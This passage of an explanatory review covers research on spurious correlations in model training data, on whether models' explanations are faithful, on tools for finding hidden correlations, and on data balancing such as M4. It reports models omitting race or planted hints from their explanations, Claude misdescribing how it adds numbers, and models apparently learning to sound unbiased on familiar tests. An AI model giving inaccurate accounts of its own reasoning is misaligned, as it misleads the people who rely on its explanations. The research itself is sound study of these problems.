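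Some of the remaining errors come from randomness in the models' answers. For Qwen3-32B, an observer who always knew the model's most likely answer would reach an NSG of only 77.8%. The measured NSG was 35.6%, so better explanations could have improved the observers' predictions a great deal.

#### Can both results be right?

Explanations can help people predict a model's decisions well on average even if they never mention a particular bias. Suppose a candidate's race changes a model's decision in 10% of cases, and the model's explanations always omit race. An observer who reads them will expect race to make no difference and will be right 90% of the time. An employer would still want to know about the other 10%, because those are the candidates the model treats unfairly. Race may also have had little effect on the answers in the income task, in which case the explanations had nothing to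 omit.

The NSG also differed by subject. It was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for the moral dilemmas, where models have more reason to avoid certain statements. So a user can learn something from a model's reasons for a diagnosis, but can't conclude from them that the model ignored the patient's race.

### Does reasoning first make the reasons honest?

A chain of thought might be more faithful than an explanation written afterwards, because it can influence the answer. Early evidence on reasoning models was discouraging. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) reports a 2025 finding by Chen, Benton and colleagues that these models rarely disclosed hints in the prompt that had clearly influenced their answers. Mayne and colleagues point out that planted hints mislead newer models less often, which makes this kind of test less informative.

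In *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026), Pearman, Osborne and colleagues examined gender stereotypes in five open models. They used four sets of multiple-choice questions that don't contain enough information to answer them, so the correct choice is always an option such as "Cannot be determined". Each model answered once directly and once after writing out its reasoning.

Reasoning helped some of the smaller models. On BBQ, Llama-3-8B abstained in 43% of cases without reasoning and 76% with it. The results were less encouraging for QwQ, the only model in the study whose developer had trained it specifically to reason. In the table, a positive stereotype score means that the model chose stereotyped answers more often than the opposite answers.

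| Question set | Abstained, without and with reasoning | Stereotype score, without and with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 97.2% → 98.8% | 0.128 → 0.276 |
| SocioEconomicQA | 85.1% → 68.1% | 0.690 → 0.698 |
| StereoSet | 63.9% → 63.9% | 0.348 → 0.696 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 78.2% → 76.7% | 0.112 → 0.311 |

Pearman and colleagues write that reasoning consistently lowered QwQ's abstention rate, but their figures show that it rose slightly on BBQ and did not change on StereoSet. The stereotype score rose on all four sets. On BBQ, the score appears to be based on the 1% to 3% of questions where the model failed to abstain, so that increase deserves little weight.

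Three of the researchers labeled 257 reasoning chains by hand and trained classifiers to label another 27,308. Some chains that led to a stereotyped answer contained an openly biased statement. Others contained coherent reasoning with no stated bias, reasoning that contradicted the final answer, or the dismissal of an option because of its grammar. Checking the chains for biased statements would therefore catch only some of the stereotyped answers.

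The models made openly biased statements only on SocioEconomicQA, which Pearman and colleagues describe as the only test set released after the models' training data ended. They suggest that the models had learned to sound unbiased on familiar tests. If so, the absence of biased statements on a standard test would be weak evidence of how a model would answer new questions. But SocioEconomicQA also covers different subjects from the other sets, and these could bring out more stereotypes even if the models had never seen any of the tests.

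### Judges with false labels

In the hiring experiments, the model had the whole resume to draw on, so it is hard to say what the ideal explanation would have been. Tapwal and colleagues avoided this difficulty by having models compare texts of nearly equal quality. They had a language model write two paraphrases of the same summary, then asked five small open models to judge which was better and explain why. The judges saw the summaries without labels, with labels attributing one to a language model and the other to an older program, with those labels swapped, or with an impressive but meaningless badge added. Since the texts stayed the same, a faithful judge had no reason to change its verdict or its explanation.

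False labels barely moved the ordinary judges' verdicts toward the label. Meaningless badges and the labels that the researchers treated as true had more effect. Nearly all the movement in verdicts under the "true" labels was toward the favored text, but that share could be just as high if only a few verdicts had changed. A more informative result is that when the judges first saw swapped labels and then learned the "true" ones, they changed their verdicts 76% to 85% of the time.

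The paper also reports that explanations changed substantially even when the verdict stayed the same. The distance between explanations with and without labels was 0.75 to 0.81, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (opposite). These figures are hard to accept as stated because the formula is (1 − cosine)/2, so a distance of 0.75 implies a cosine of −0.5, which would be extraordinary for two short paragraphs comparing the same summaries. The measure of whether explanations echoed the label is also weak evidence. Its highest value was 0.43, for Mistral-7B, but the scorer chooses between two descriptions, and an explanation unrelated to either could easily score about 0.5. The paper gives no confidence intervals. It suggests that irrelevant labels can alter a judge's reasons, but it doesn't establish how often they do.

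Tapwal and colleagues also tried two ways of making judges reason first. Telling judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency made little difference, and they still changed 76% to 82% of their verdicts when the labels changed. The other method required judges to quote evidence for each criterion and then score the texts using only those notes, which reduced the changes to between 5% and 22% of verdicts. Part of the improvement comes from ties, which judges using this method declared for more than 80% of the near-equal pairs. A tie is the right verdict for those pairs, but it also leaves fewer preferences for a label to overturn.

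### How Claude adds numbers

A model can misdescribe how it reached an answer even in arithmetic, where there is no bias for a developer to suppress or for the model to hide. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the internal mechanisms of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and found that it adds numbers along parallel paths. *Language model mysteries revealed*, a short summary of the work, also reports this finding. But when asked how it had reached a sum, the model described the method that children learn at school.

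To add 47 and 38 by the school method, a person adds 7 and 8 to get 15, writes down the 5, carries the 1, and then adds 4, 3 and 1 to get 8. Each step depends on the one before. A model could instead use parallel paths, one estimating that the sum is in the eighties and another working out that it ends in 5, which together give 85. If a model added this way, the explanation "I carried the 1" would teach a reader the school method but not how the model got its answer.

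Claude's answer is correct, but its explanation describes a standard way to do the arithmetic rather than the method the model used. No spurious correlation is involved, and there is no apparent reason for the model to hide its method. A likely cause of the mismatch is that Claude learned to explain addition from teachers and textbooks, which don't describe the parallel paths it uses internally.

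The same account fits the hiring results, but it is incomplete. Under it, we would expect models to have no self-knowledge, but Mayne and colleagues found a small advantage for models that explained their own answers.

They also measured explanations at successive stages in the training of Olmo 3, an open model, and report that faithfulness may increase during post-training. If that holds for other models, developers who reward explanations for predicting a model's answers would need to include questions where race or gender changes the answer. A reward averaged over ordinary questions would do little to train a model to mention either.

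## Whether the correlations can be found before they do harm

Curators can only change a pattern in the data if they know about it. Most of the experiments so far began with a correlation that researchers suspected or had planted themselves. To find unsuspected ones, researchers have examined attribution maps, the weights of trained models and the text of the corpus.

### A hospital tag that nobody mentioned

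If a model recognizes wolves by the snow behind them, a heatmap highlighting the snow should reveal the problem, but someone who already suspects the snow will find it more easily. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical engineer who receives a finished model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays. She does not know that the model relies on a hospital's tag in the images.

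To test whether explanations would help someone find a model's flaws, the researchers needed models with known flaws. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a signal (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the training pictures of one class. In one case, every hand X-ray of a child before puberty carried the tag "MGH". The researchers then added the signal to pictures that a model had assigned to other classes. They called the model flawed if more than 85% of its answers switched to the class with the signal, and sound if fewer than 10% switched, whichever signal was added.

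They compared attribution maps using a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. These are the results for the tag on hand X-rays:

| Maps compared | Three attribution methods | Guided Backprop, a fourth method |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed model on tagged pictures, and an ideal map that marks only the tag | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 |
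| Sound model on tagged pictures, and the same ideal map | 0.46–0.56 | 0.61 |
| Flawed and sound models, both on untagged pictures | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that the maps can confirm a suspicion. If the engineer suspects the tag and tries a tagged picture, the map will mostly mark the tag. But the maps also partly marked the tag for sound models that ignored it, so she might reject a good model. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

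Adebayo and colleagues conclude that a user who has only untagged pictures can't detect the flaw from the maps. But by their rule of thumb, similarities of 0.35 to 0.39 are weak, so three of the methods produced different maps for flawed and sound models. The engineer still couldn't use this difference, because she has only one model and doesn't know what its maps should look like.

The researchers also tested TCAV, a method that measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user names. It detected the tag and the stripes when the user asked about them, but not the blur. It also raised fewer false alarms than the maps. When the user asked only about other concepts, the flawed models looked normal.

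In a further experiment, 200 people judged whether to recommend a model that identifies dog breeds, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious signals. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation shown | No warning, sound model | No warning, flawed model | Warning, sound model | Warning, flawed model |
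|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Attribution map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concepts (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV tended to reject the flawed model. The maps and concepts were of some use to the others, since people without a warning rated the flawed model one point below the sound one. But a median rating of 3 means indecision, and an undecided engineer might well approve the model.

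### Differences that people can't see

Adebayo and colleagues' similarity scores don't show how much an explanation could reveal to a better observer. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replaced the human observer with a classifier in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. They added a small square, a stripe or random noise to one class of images in dSprites and 3dshapes, two datasets of simple computer-generated shapes.

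For each planted signal, the researchers trained 100 flawed and 100 sound models that differed in their random starting weights. They then trained a classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind to judge whether an explanation came from a flawed model. The Explainer Divergence Score is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from the remaining models, where 50% is no better than guessing.

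The score has a basis in information theory. For an ideal classifier, the average loss in bits would be

loss = 1 − D_JS,

where D_JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the explanations from flawed and sound models. It is 0 if the two kinds of model produce the same distribution of explanations and 1 if their explanations never overlap. Real classifiers fell too far short of the ideal for this to work well, so Cardozo and colleagues reported accuracy instead.

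| Explanation | dSprites: square, stripe, noise | 3dshapes: square, stripe, noise |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution map | 80%, 83%, 72% | 100%, 100%, 99% |
| Influential training examples | 89%, 88%, 80% | 68%, 87%, 70% |
| Extracted concepts | 72%, 71%, 74% | 60%, 72%, 57% |

On 3dshapes, the classifier could identify a flawed model almost perfectly, even from maps of pictures that had no planted signal and belonged to an unaffected class. The maps therefore contained a lot of information about the flaw, but Cardozo and colleagues found nothing in them that a person could obviously use.

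This result is compatible with Adebayo and colleagues' user study, and it doesn't yet give the engineer a tool. The classifier had learned from 140 models whose flaws the researchers knew, and the flawed ones all had the same planted signal as those in the test. To build such a collection, the engineer would already have to know what to look for. A harder test would train the classifier on models with squares and stripes, then test it on models with noise. Success would suggest that flawed models share something that reveals even an unfamiliar correlation.

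### Firemen and fire trucks

An explanation that names the correlation would be much easier to use than a heatmap. Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, describe a method called BEE that looks for such names in a classifier's weights. It uses the vectors that a model like CLIP computes for pictures and words:

1. Turn each class name, such as "fire truck", into a vector, and use these vectors as the starting weights of a simple linear classifier.
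2. Train the classifier on labeled pictures. Each class's weights drift from the class name towards whatever helps to recognize its pictures.
3. Have another model write captions for the training pictures, and extract phrases from them.
4. Remove phrases that refer to one of the classes, using a dictionary of related words, a language model or both.
5. Score each remaining phrase by how close it is to the trained weights of each class, and keep the highest-scoring ones.

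If w_k is the trained weight vector of class k and M(c) is the vector for phrase c, the score is

score(k, c) = w_k · M(c) − min over k′ of w_k′ · M(c).

The second term lowers the score of phrases that are close to every class. Suppose the weights for the class "fire truck" start at (1, 0) and the phrase "firemen" has the vector (0.6, 0.8), so their dot product is 0.6. The training pictures often show firefighters next to the trucks, and the weights drift to (0.8, 0.6), which raises the dot product to 0.96. If the lowest dot product between "firemen" and any class is 0.1, subtracting it gives "firemen" a score of 0.86 for "fire truck".

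The formula uses only the final weights, so a high score doesn't prove that the class moved towards the phrase during training. In this example, most of the similarity was there before training. Păduraru and colleagues acknowledge that BEE can't show whether an association came from the classifier's training pictures or was already in CLIP.

They applied BEE to a CLIP model they had trained to classify ImageNet pictures. To check BEE's findings, they used an image generator to make 1,000 pictures for each of several descriptions and inspected the results by hand.

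| Animal | Added to the picture | Correct without and with the addition | Wrong class that BEE predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peafowl | Firemen | 100% → 5.3% | Fire truck, 93.4% |
| Bernese mountain dog | Shrimp and pasta | 99.8% → 10.6% | American lobster, 37.2% |
| Mexican hairless dog | A man reading a newspaper | 47.5% → 0.9% | Crossword, 36.6% |

None of the pictures contained a fire truck, a lobster or a crossword. An ordinary test would probably miss these errors, because ImageNet has only about 50 validation pictures per class and few pictures show a peafowl with a fireman. Unlike methods that search a model's mistakes for patterns, BEE doesn't need any pictures that expose the correlation.

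The size of the effect is less certain. A smaller check used 20 pictures of a peafowl alone and 20 of a peafowl with a firefighter, all generated by ChatGPT-4o. Accuracy was 100% on the first set and 50% on the second, where every wrong answer was "fire truck". Păduraru and colleagues report similar results for real news photographs.

Many other ImageNet classifiers also made errors on the generated pictures, which suggests that the correlation comes at least partly from ImageNet. But their accuracy varied widely. With firemen in the picture, AlexNet recognized the peafowl only 4.6% of the time and EfficientNetV2-S 98.3%. Two published versions of ResNet-50, which share an architecture but have different weights, scored 30.1% and 80.1%. A correlation that BEE finds in one model may therefore be nearly harmless in another trained on the same pictures.

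BEE also works on text. In notes about chest X-rays, it linked the phrase "chest examination" to the label "no finding", probably because notes on healthy patients often mention the examination without naming a disease. Adding the phrase to every note lowered the classifier's recall for notes with a finding by 2.2%, a small drop that means missing a few more sick patients.

Păduraru and colleagues also tested whether a developer could use the phrases to repair a model. They removed every bird on an unusual background from the training set for waterbirds and landbirds, so the data contained no counterexamples. Then they added a penalty for placing a phrase closer to one class than to the other. Worst-group accuracy rose from 43.2% to 57.9% with BEE's phrases and to 46.6% with random phrases. On the hair-color test, it rose only from 9.6% to 10.4%.

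BEE can only find correlations with things named in the captions. A caption might include firemen but leave out a hospital tag, and CLIP's vectors may not represent fine details such as the noise from a particular scanner. For ImageNet, 368,170 phrases remained after filtering, so someone still has to judge which of the top-scoring ones matter. The method also needs a fixed list of classes, which a chatbot writing free text doesn't have.

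### Was the background really to blame?

Finding a correlation also involves ruling out other causes of an error. CLIP models recognized fewer animals on the harder backgrounds of the CounterAnimal test. Wang and colleagues took this as evidence that the models relied on the background. *Concept Regions Matter* disputes this inference because the pictures also differed in other ways. For example, flamingos on one background might stand in different poses from those on another.

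To find out which part of a picture CLIP used, the paper introduces a method called cluster-based concept importance (CCI). CCI groups image patches with similar internal vectors, so that one group might cover the water and another the bird. It then blocks the model's attention to one group at a time and measures how much the caption's score falls. If the score is s normally and s_k without group k, the group's importance is

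w_k = (s − s_k) / Σ (s − s_j),

where the sum runs over all groups. Suppose the score is 0.30, and falls to 0.20 without the water and 0.25 without the bird. With no other groups, the water's importance is 0.10/0.15, or about 67%.

In one picture, CLIP correctly identified a water ouzel mainly from the water around it. In another, it focused on a jaguar but called it a cheetah. So whether an answer is correct doesn't reliably show whether the model used the animal or the background.

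The researchers classified CLIP's errors on CounterAnimal by whether the important regions lay mostly on the animal or the background. CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the pictures with easier backgrounds and 46.6% of those with harder ones. The background accounted for only 6.23% of the errors in the first set and 7.26% in the second, or about 2.0% and 3.4% of the pictures in the respective sets. These errors therefore explain 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap. Across the test, CLIP confused similar-looking animals in 60.4% of its errors.

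To vary one factor at a time, the researchers built a dataset called COVAR. They took 50 pictures from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place each object on 20 backgrounds. They then changed the viewpoint, size or orientation of the objects, for a total of 396,000 pictures.

Changing only the background lowered CLIP's accuracy by an average of 23.8 percentage points. CLIP got 47.8% of these pictures wrong, but CCI attributed only 15.6% of the errors to the background. Those errors account for about 7.5% of the pictures, far fewer than you would expect from a drop of 23.8 points.

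The editing model may have damaged some of the objects, which would explain part of the difference. But a background can also change an answer without being the most important region. If CLIP scores "jaguar" and "cheetah" almost equally, a little grass might change its answer even though most of the evidence comes from the animal's coat. CCI would count this as a confusion between similar animals, while removing the grass would make the background look responsible. A heatmap centered on the animal therefore doesn't rule out reliance on the background, though the paper is right that a drop in accuracy doesn't prove it.

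Making the objects smaller had the clearest effect on CCI's results, raising the share of errors attributed to the background from 15.6% to 33.9% for the same CLIP model. Larger models were more accurate but not clearly less dependent on the background. Among three models trained on LAION-2B, this share was 16.9% for the smallest and 17.8% for the largest on the pictures with new backgrounds.

### An explanation tool with the same bias

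Some tools use a language model to explain what happens inside a language model. Unlike the self-explanations that Matton and colleagues tested, these explanations start from the model's internal activity. But the model that describes this activity has learned correlations of its own.

*Faithful-Patchscopes* (Gong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies a tool called Patchscopes. Suppose a model reads "Here is a purple broccoli." Patchscopes copies the model's internal vector for "broccoli" and inserts it in place of the "x" in the question "The color of x is green or purple?" The vector should contain the information that the broccoli is purple, but the model often answers "green".

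The researchers built a dataset of questions about color, gender, culture and age. For the color questions, they counted how often the names of objects and colors occurred together in part of RedPajama, a public corpus that imitates the training data of Meta's Llama models. They treated the color that occurred most often with an object as the usual answer, and put the second most common color in the context. For the other subjects, they took the usual answers from an earlier study of which answers models tend to give.

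They then separated the objects whose usual color a model clearly preferred, even without context, from the rest. Patchscopes gave the color in the context less often for the first group, by 11.84% to 28.47% depending on the model. On the gender questions, Llama 3 8B never gave the pronoun from the context.

The corpus counts help explain which objects the models are biased about. For the smallest Llama model, an increase of one standard deviation in the gap between the two colors' counts multiplied the odds of a bias by about 9.3. But the counts alone predicted the bias poorly, scoring 0.619 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Gong and colleagues call this analysis causal, although they didn't retrain a model on an altered corpus.

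Their remedy, called BALOR, asks the question a second time with the word "broccoli" and no inserted vector. The answer shows what the model would say from habit, and BALOR subtracts this from the first answer:

adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with the vector − α × score without it.

Suppose "green" scores 2.0 with the vector and 3.0 without it, and "purple" scores 1.5 with it and 0.5 without it. With α = 1, the adjusted scores are 1.0 for "green" and 2.5 for "purple", so the answer changes from "green" to "purple".

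The table shows how often the models gave the color from the context, before and after this adjustment:

| Model | Choice of two colors | Free answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 37.1% → 49.4% | 5.4% → 52.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 39.1% → 71.7% | 14.2% → 69.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.4% → 56.4% | 11.0% → 47.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 48.2% → 73.5% | 18.4% → 68.9% |

These gains are large, but the usual color was always wrong in this test, so a method that just avoided it would also do well, especially with only two options. Even for free answers, the correct color was the second most common one, so such a method would be likely to choose it next. A good check would be to start with "Here is a green broccoli" and see whether the adjusted answer is still "green". If it changed to "purple", BALOR would have replaced a bias toward the usual color with a bias against it.

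### Searching the corpus

Researchers with access to a corpus can look for a correlation directly. WIMBD, short for "What's In My Big Data?", is a set of tools for counting and searching text in large open corpora. A curator could use it to count how often pages about kidney function mention race, but she would first have to think of checking for race.

OLMoTrace starts with an answer from one of the open OLMo models and finds passages in the training data that match parts of it word for word. A user who notices a strange claim about muscle mass could find pages with the same wording without suspecting them in advance. But a match doesn't prove that the page caused the answer, and a search for exact wording misses the less direct sources that Nadkarni and colleagues' experiments point to.

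Both tools need an open corpus, and the developers of most leading commercial models don't publish theirs. Outsiders can search a substitute, as Gong and colleagues did with RedPajama, but a substitute may have different skews. They used the same counts for Qwen3, whose developer, Alibaba, has no connection with Llama. The surname experiment showed that detectors based on a model's confidence fail when a correlation is strong, so they can't replace a search of the corpus.

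Outsiders can still use Matton and colleagues' method to look for unsuspected influences on a model's answers. The method can reveal that race affects the model's estimate of kidney function, but not whether the cause lies in old medical papers or in post-training.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Under the European Commission's template, developers list the main datasets, the types of data and the web domains that supplied the most scraped text. They don't have to release the text itself or report how often terms occur together. A researcher might learn from the summary that a developer scraped a large medical website, but not how many of its pages still recommend the racial adjustment.

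## What curating the data changes, and what it costs

A curator who finds a misleading pattern in a corpus can delete the documents that contain it, change how often they occur, rewrite them, or add new ones. These methods repair different defects, and some damage the corpus in other ways. Nearly all the evidence about these operations concerns the trained models' answers, not their explanations.

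### Choosing which pictures to keep

The most common filter for captioned pictures uses an existing model such as CLIP to compute the similarity between each picture and its caption, then drops the pairs that score below a threshold. This removes junk, such as a photograph of a cow with the caption "IMG_2041". Much of the DataComp-1B dataset's quality comes from a filter of this kind.

Such a filter can also make a skew worse. In the earlier example with two numbers per vector, the "cow" caption had the vector (0.6, 0.8). A picture of a cow on grass, with the vector (1, 1), has a similarity of 0.99 to that caption, while a picture of a cow on sand, with the vector (1, −1), has a similarity of −0.14. A filter with a threshold of 0.3 would keep the first picture and drop the second, although both captions are correct. The next model would learn from a corpus with fewer counterexamples.

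In practice, the benefits of filtering seem to outweigh this risk, since CLIP models trained on filtered datasets performed better on the unusual backgrounds in the CounterAnimal test.

The developers of DFN-2B trained a filter, which they call a data filtering network, on image-text pairs they trusted, then used it to select pairs from a much larger pool. The result depends on the trusted pairs. If nearly all the cows in them stand on grass, the filter may be more likely to select other pictures of cows on grass.

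MetaCLIP's developers balanced their data by matching captions against a long list of terms and limiting how many image-caption pairs each common term could contribute, so that popular subjects didn't crowd out rare ones. This does little to change what a subject appears with. If 475 of 500 cow pictures show grass, the other 25 show sand, and the limit is 100, a random selection will contain about 95 pictures with grass and 5 with sand. A picture whose caption also mentions a rarer term, such as "dunes", has a second chance of selection, which might help slightly.

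To break the link between cows and grass, the curator has to use equal numbers of pictures of cows on grass and on sand. She could discard 450 pictures of cows on grass, leaving 25 to match the 25 on sand, or she could find or make 450 more pictures of cows on sand.

| Operation | What it can fix | What it can leave behind |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering by caption score or learned filter | Captions that don't match their pictures | Correlations in well-matched pairs |
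| Balancing by metadata | Too few examples of rare subjects | Skews in what a subject appears with |
| Balancing an attribute against a label | A skew the curator knows about | Unknown skews and missing combinations |
| Rewriting documents | False or prejudiced statements | Errors that the rewriter adds or misses |
| Adding cases | Missing combinations | False statements elsewhere in the corpus |

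### Balancing gender and occupation

In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained more than 150 models to find out how balancing the training data affects CLIP. They distinguish two kinds of bias. Let s be 1 if a picture shows a woman and 0 if it shows a man, let π be the share of women the curator wants, and let y be 1 if the person is a pilot.

representation bias = |π − E[s]|

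association bias = |E[y | s = 1] − E[y | s = 0]|

E is the average over the dataset. Representation bias concerns how often a group appears, and association bias concerns how often it appears with a label. If there are several groups and labels, the measure is the largest difference among them. Here is an invented set of 100 pictures:

| | Pilots | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 30 | 30 |
| Women | 10 | 30 |

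Women appear in 40% of the pictures and the target is 50%, so the representation bias is 0.1. Half of the men are pilots but only a quarter of the women are, so the association bias is 0.25.

Suppose the curator deletes 20 of the men who aren't pilots. There are now 40 men and 40 women, so the representation bias is gone. But 30 of the 40 remaining men are pilots, so the association bias has doubled to 0.5. Balancing how often each group appears can therefore strengthen a stereotype.

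#### How M4 chooses the weights

The team's algorithm, Multi-Modal Moment Matching (M4), deals with both biases together. It gives each picture a weight q between 0 and 1 and looks for weights that meet two constraints:

|E[q(s − π)]| ≤ ε_R

|E[q(s − π)y]| ≤ ε_D

The first constraint is first-order because it involves only the group, and the second is second-order because it involves the group and the label together. ε_R and ε_D are small tolerances.

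In the invented set, with every weight at 1, the first average is (40 × 0.5 − 60 × 0.5)/100 = −0.1. The second is (10 × 0.5 − 30 × 0.5)/100, which is also −0.1. Lowering only the male pilots' weight to 1/3 makes both averages 0. The curator then keeps each picture with a probability equal to its weight, which leaves about 10 male pilots, 10 female pilots, 30 other men and 30 other women. No weights that meet both constraints exactly would keep more than these 80 pictures.

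A web dataset has many overlapping groups and labels, and the constraints can conflict. M4 therefore minimizes

½ E[u(q − η)²] + V × (total violation of the constraints),

where η is the share of the data to keep, u is the usefulness of each example and V sets how strictly to enforce the constraints. The algorithm reads one example at a time and adjusts a penalty for each constraint. Pictures that would worsen a violation get lower weights.

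Alabdulmohsin and colleagues applied M4 to WebLI, a Google dataset of web pictures and captions, and could keep about 90% of the pairs. They identified gender and occupation using both an image classifier and words in the captions, and balanced every combination of the two sources. CLIP learns from both pictures and captions, and a caption may mention a male doctor even if the classifier finds no doctor in the picture.

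#### Two biases with different responses

The team compared the original data with two balanced versions. One removed the correlation between gender and occupation, and the other also removed correlations between gender and 42 proxies, which are related things such as briefcases, tools and computers. Without this second step, CLIP might still associate pilots with men, because cockpits look like machines and machines appear with men elsewhere in the data.

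Representation bias was measured as the difference between the probabilities the models gave to "man" and "woman" on 8,000 ImageNet pictures, most of which have nothing to do with people. More training on the original data barely reduced this difference. Balancing the data reduced it more, and including the proxies helped further, especially in models with long vectors and a lot of training.

Association bias was measured by how differently the models scored pictures of men and women for each occupation. Longer training on the original data increased this bias. Balancing the data reduced it, but less so when proxies for gender were balanced too, probably because the extra constraints competed with the important one. The paper also warns that balancing an incomplete list of proxies can increase a model's dependence on gender.

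The balanced models still recognized gender. On pictures of people, the researchers found no significant difference in how well the balanced and unbalanced models told men from women.

#### Early or late?

A company that adapts someone else's model can balance only the data it adds at the end. To test whether that is enough, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues split training into two stages, one with original data and one with balanced data, and varied the order and length of the stages.

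Representation bias depended mostly on the data used at the end of training, even when it made up only 10% of the training. Association bias depended on how much of the training used balanced data, whether that part came first or last. Brief fine-tuning on balanced data can therefore stop a model from predicting "man" too often, but it removes little of the link between men and pilots. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues recommend balancing the data from the start. Their result supports the view that a company can't easily remove a spurious correlation inherited from a foundation model, at least by fine-tuning briefly on balanced data.

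#### Why quality went up and down

Balancing made the models more accurate at classifying pictures but worse at retrieval, which means finding the right caption for a picture or the right picture for a caption. This happened because M4, the balancing method, mainly dropped pictures of people as a side effect. The number of objects that a detector labeled "adult" fell by about 25%. Few categories in ImageNet, a classification test, involve people, but about 40% of the pictures in COCO, a retrieval test, have captions that mention them.

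To check this, the researchers deleted pictures of people at random instead of balancing the data. Classification improved and retrieval got worse, just as before. So the gain in classification isn't evidence that removing a stereotype helps a model recognize objects. Replacing gendered words in captions with neutral ones, such as "person", kept the pictures in the dataset and largely avoided the side effects.

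The team then combined balancing with a filter that removed poorly matched captions. They tested this on SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP but with a different loss function, trained on 10 billion examples instead of 1 billion. They showed it one man and one woman and asked which had a given occupation, such as nurse. The first three rows give the largest gap for any occupation.

| Measure | Without balancing | With balancing |
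|---|---|---|
| Gender gap, FairFace pictures | 38.8 points | 29.9 points |
| Gender gap, UTKFace pictures | 38.2 points | 33.7 points |
| Gender gap, MIAP pictures | 28.4 points | 20.5 points |
| ImageNet accuracy | 77.0% | 77.5% |
| Right caption among the top five, COCO | 86.0% | 87.1% |
| Right caption among the top five, Flickr | 98.5% | 98.8% |

A gap of 38.8 points means the model chose one gender about 69% of the time and the other 31%. After balancing, the split was still 65 to 35. The gains in quality are small, and the paper gives no margin of error for them. The experiment changed the filter, the model and the amount of training at the same time, so it doesn't show which change removed the drop in retrieval performance.

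Alabdulmohsin and colleagues conclude that balancing the data helps but can't produce fair behavior on its own. Schwartz and Stanovsky likewise expected balancing to be only a partial remedy for social biases.

### Can small models test changes to a corpus?

Few researchers can afford to train 150 models. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) asked whether small language models could replace larger ones in such experiments. Their models come from the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on about 100 million words, roughly as many as a 13-year-old may have encountered. The model they chose takes about 30 hours to train on a single graphics processor, compared with more than 500 hours for BERT.

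They first compared how about eight existing treatments, such as extra training on text with swapped genders, changed language ability and bias in the small model and in BERT. They measured bias with StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two tests of whether a model prefers stereotyped sentences to their opposites. The changes in the two models had a correlation of 0.981.

That number is less conclusive than it sounds. It is a canonical correlation, calculated using the weighted mixture of ability and bias in each model that gives the highest agreement, so a high value is easy to reach with so few treatments. A second BabyLM, which took about as long to train as BERT, reached only 0.796. All these treatments also came after pretraining, so the comparison doesn't directly test whether small models respond like BERT to a changed corpus.

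The researchers then changed the corpus and trained the small model from scratch each time:

| Change to the corpus | Stereotype bias | Language ability |
|---|---|---|
| Add a gender-swapped copy of every sentence with a gendered word | Clearly lower | Slower to develop, then close to normal |
| Add as many copies of random sentences | Slightly lower | Similar loss |
| Rewrite toxic sentences with Llama 3.3 70B | Slightly lower | Slightly better |
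| Delete toxic sentences | Much lower | Slightly worse |
| Delete as many harmless sentences | Smaller reduction than from deleting toxic ones | Similar loss |
| Swap references to race and gender at random | Lower than with gender-swapped copies | Slightly better |

The controls in the second and fifth rows make this study more convincing than most. Any change to a corpus also changes its size or repeats some of its text. The controls show that these side effects explain the loss of ability but not most of the reduction in bias.

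Only about 3.4% of the sentences were toxic or hateful, yet deleting them worked much better than rewriting them. Trhlik and colleagues suggest that Llama may have introduced its own style and biases when rewriting. A politely worded sentence may also still have linked a group to the same stereotype. A curator who uses a language model to clean documents should check for both problems.

The paper plots these results without giving exact figures. It reports repeated runs with different random settings only for the gender-swapped copies, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The last change in the table also reduced bias in an earlier experiment with a larger model, RoBERTa, which is some evidence that the small model is a fair stand-in for larger ones.

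The evidence is weaker for chatbots. The BabyLMs in these experiments fill in missing words, and Trhlik and colleagues say these models can't replace ones that write text. They recommend using the BabyLMs to find promising changes, which researchers should then confirm on larger models. These BabyLMs also can't explain their answers, so experiments on them can't show how curation affects explanations.

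### What filters remove along with bad text

Deleting toxic text can also delete the language of particular groups. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) looked for African American Language (AAL) in 12 open corpora. Many African Americans use AAL, a variety of English with its own grammatical rules. For example, the "be" in "he be driving" shows that he drives habitually.

A classifier labeled 0.18% of the documents in RedPajama-v2 as AAL, the highest share of any corpus. The original RedPajama had 0.007%, and FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational text, had 0.0009%, or nine documents in a million.

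The classifier was not very accurate. Three native speakers of AAL with training in linguistics read 1,054 of the texts it had flagged in C4, a widely used web corpus. They found features of AAL in 44.7% of the texts where the classifier was least confident, but in only 23.0% of those where it was most confident. Many of the other texts were lists of search terms or artists' names. So most of the flagged texts probably weren't AAL, though the classifier may also have missed some that were.

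Much of the AAL in C4 was also a poor sample of how people speak:

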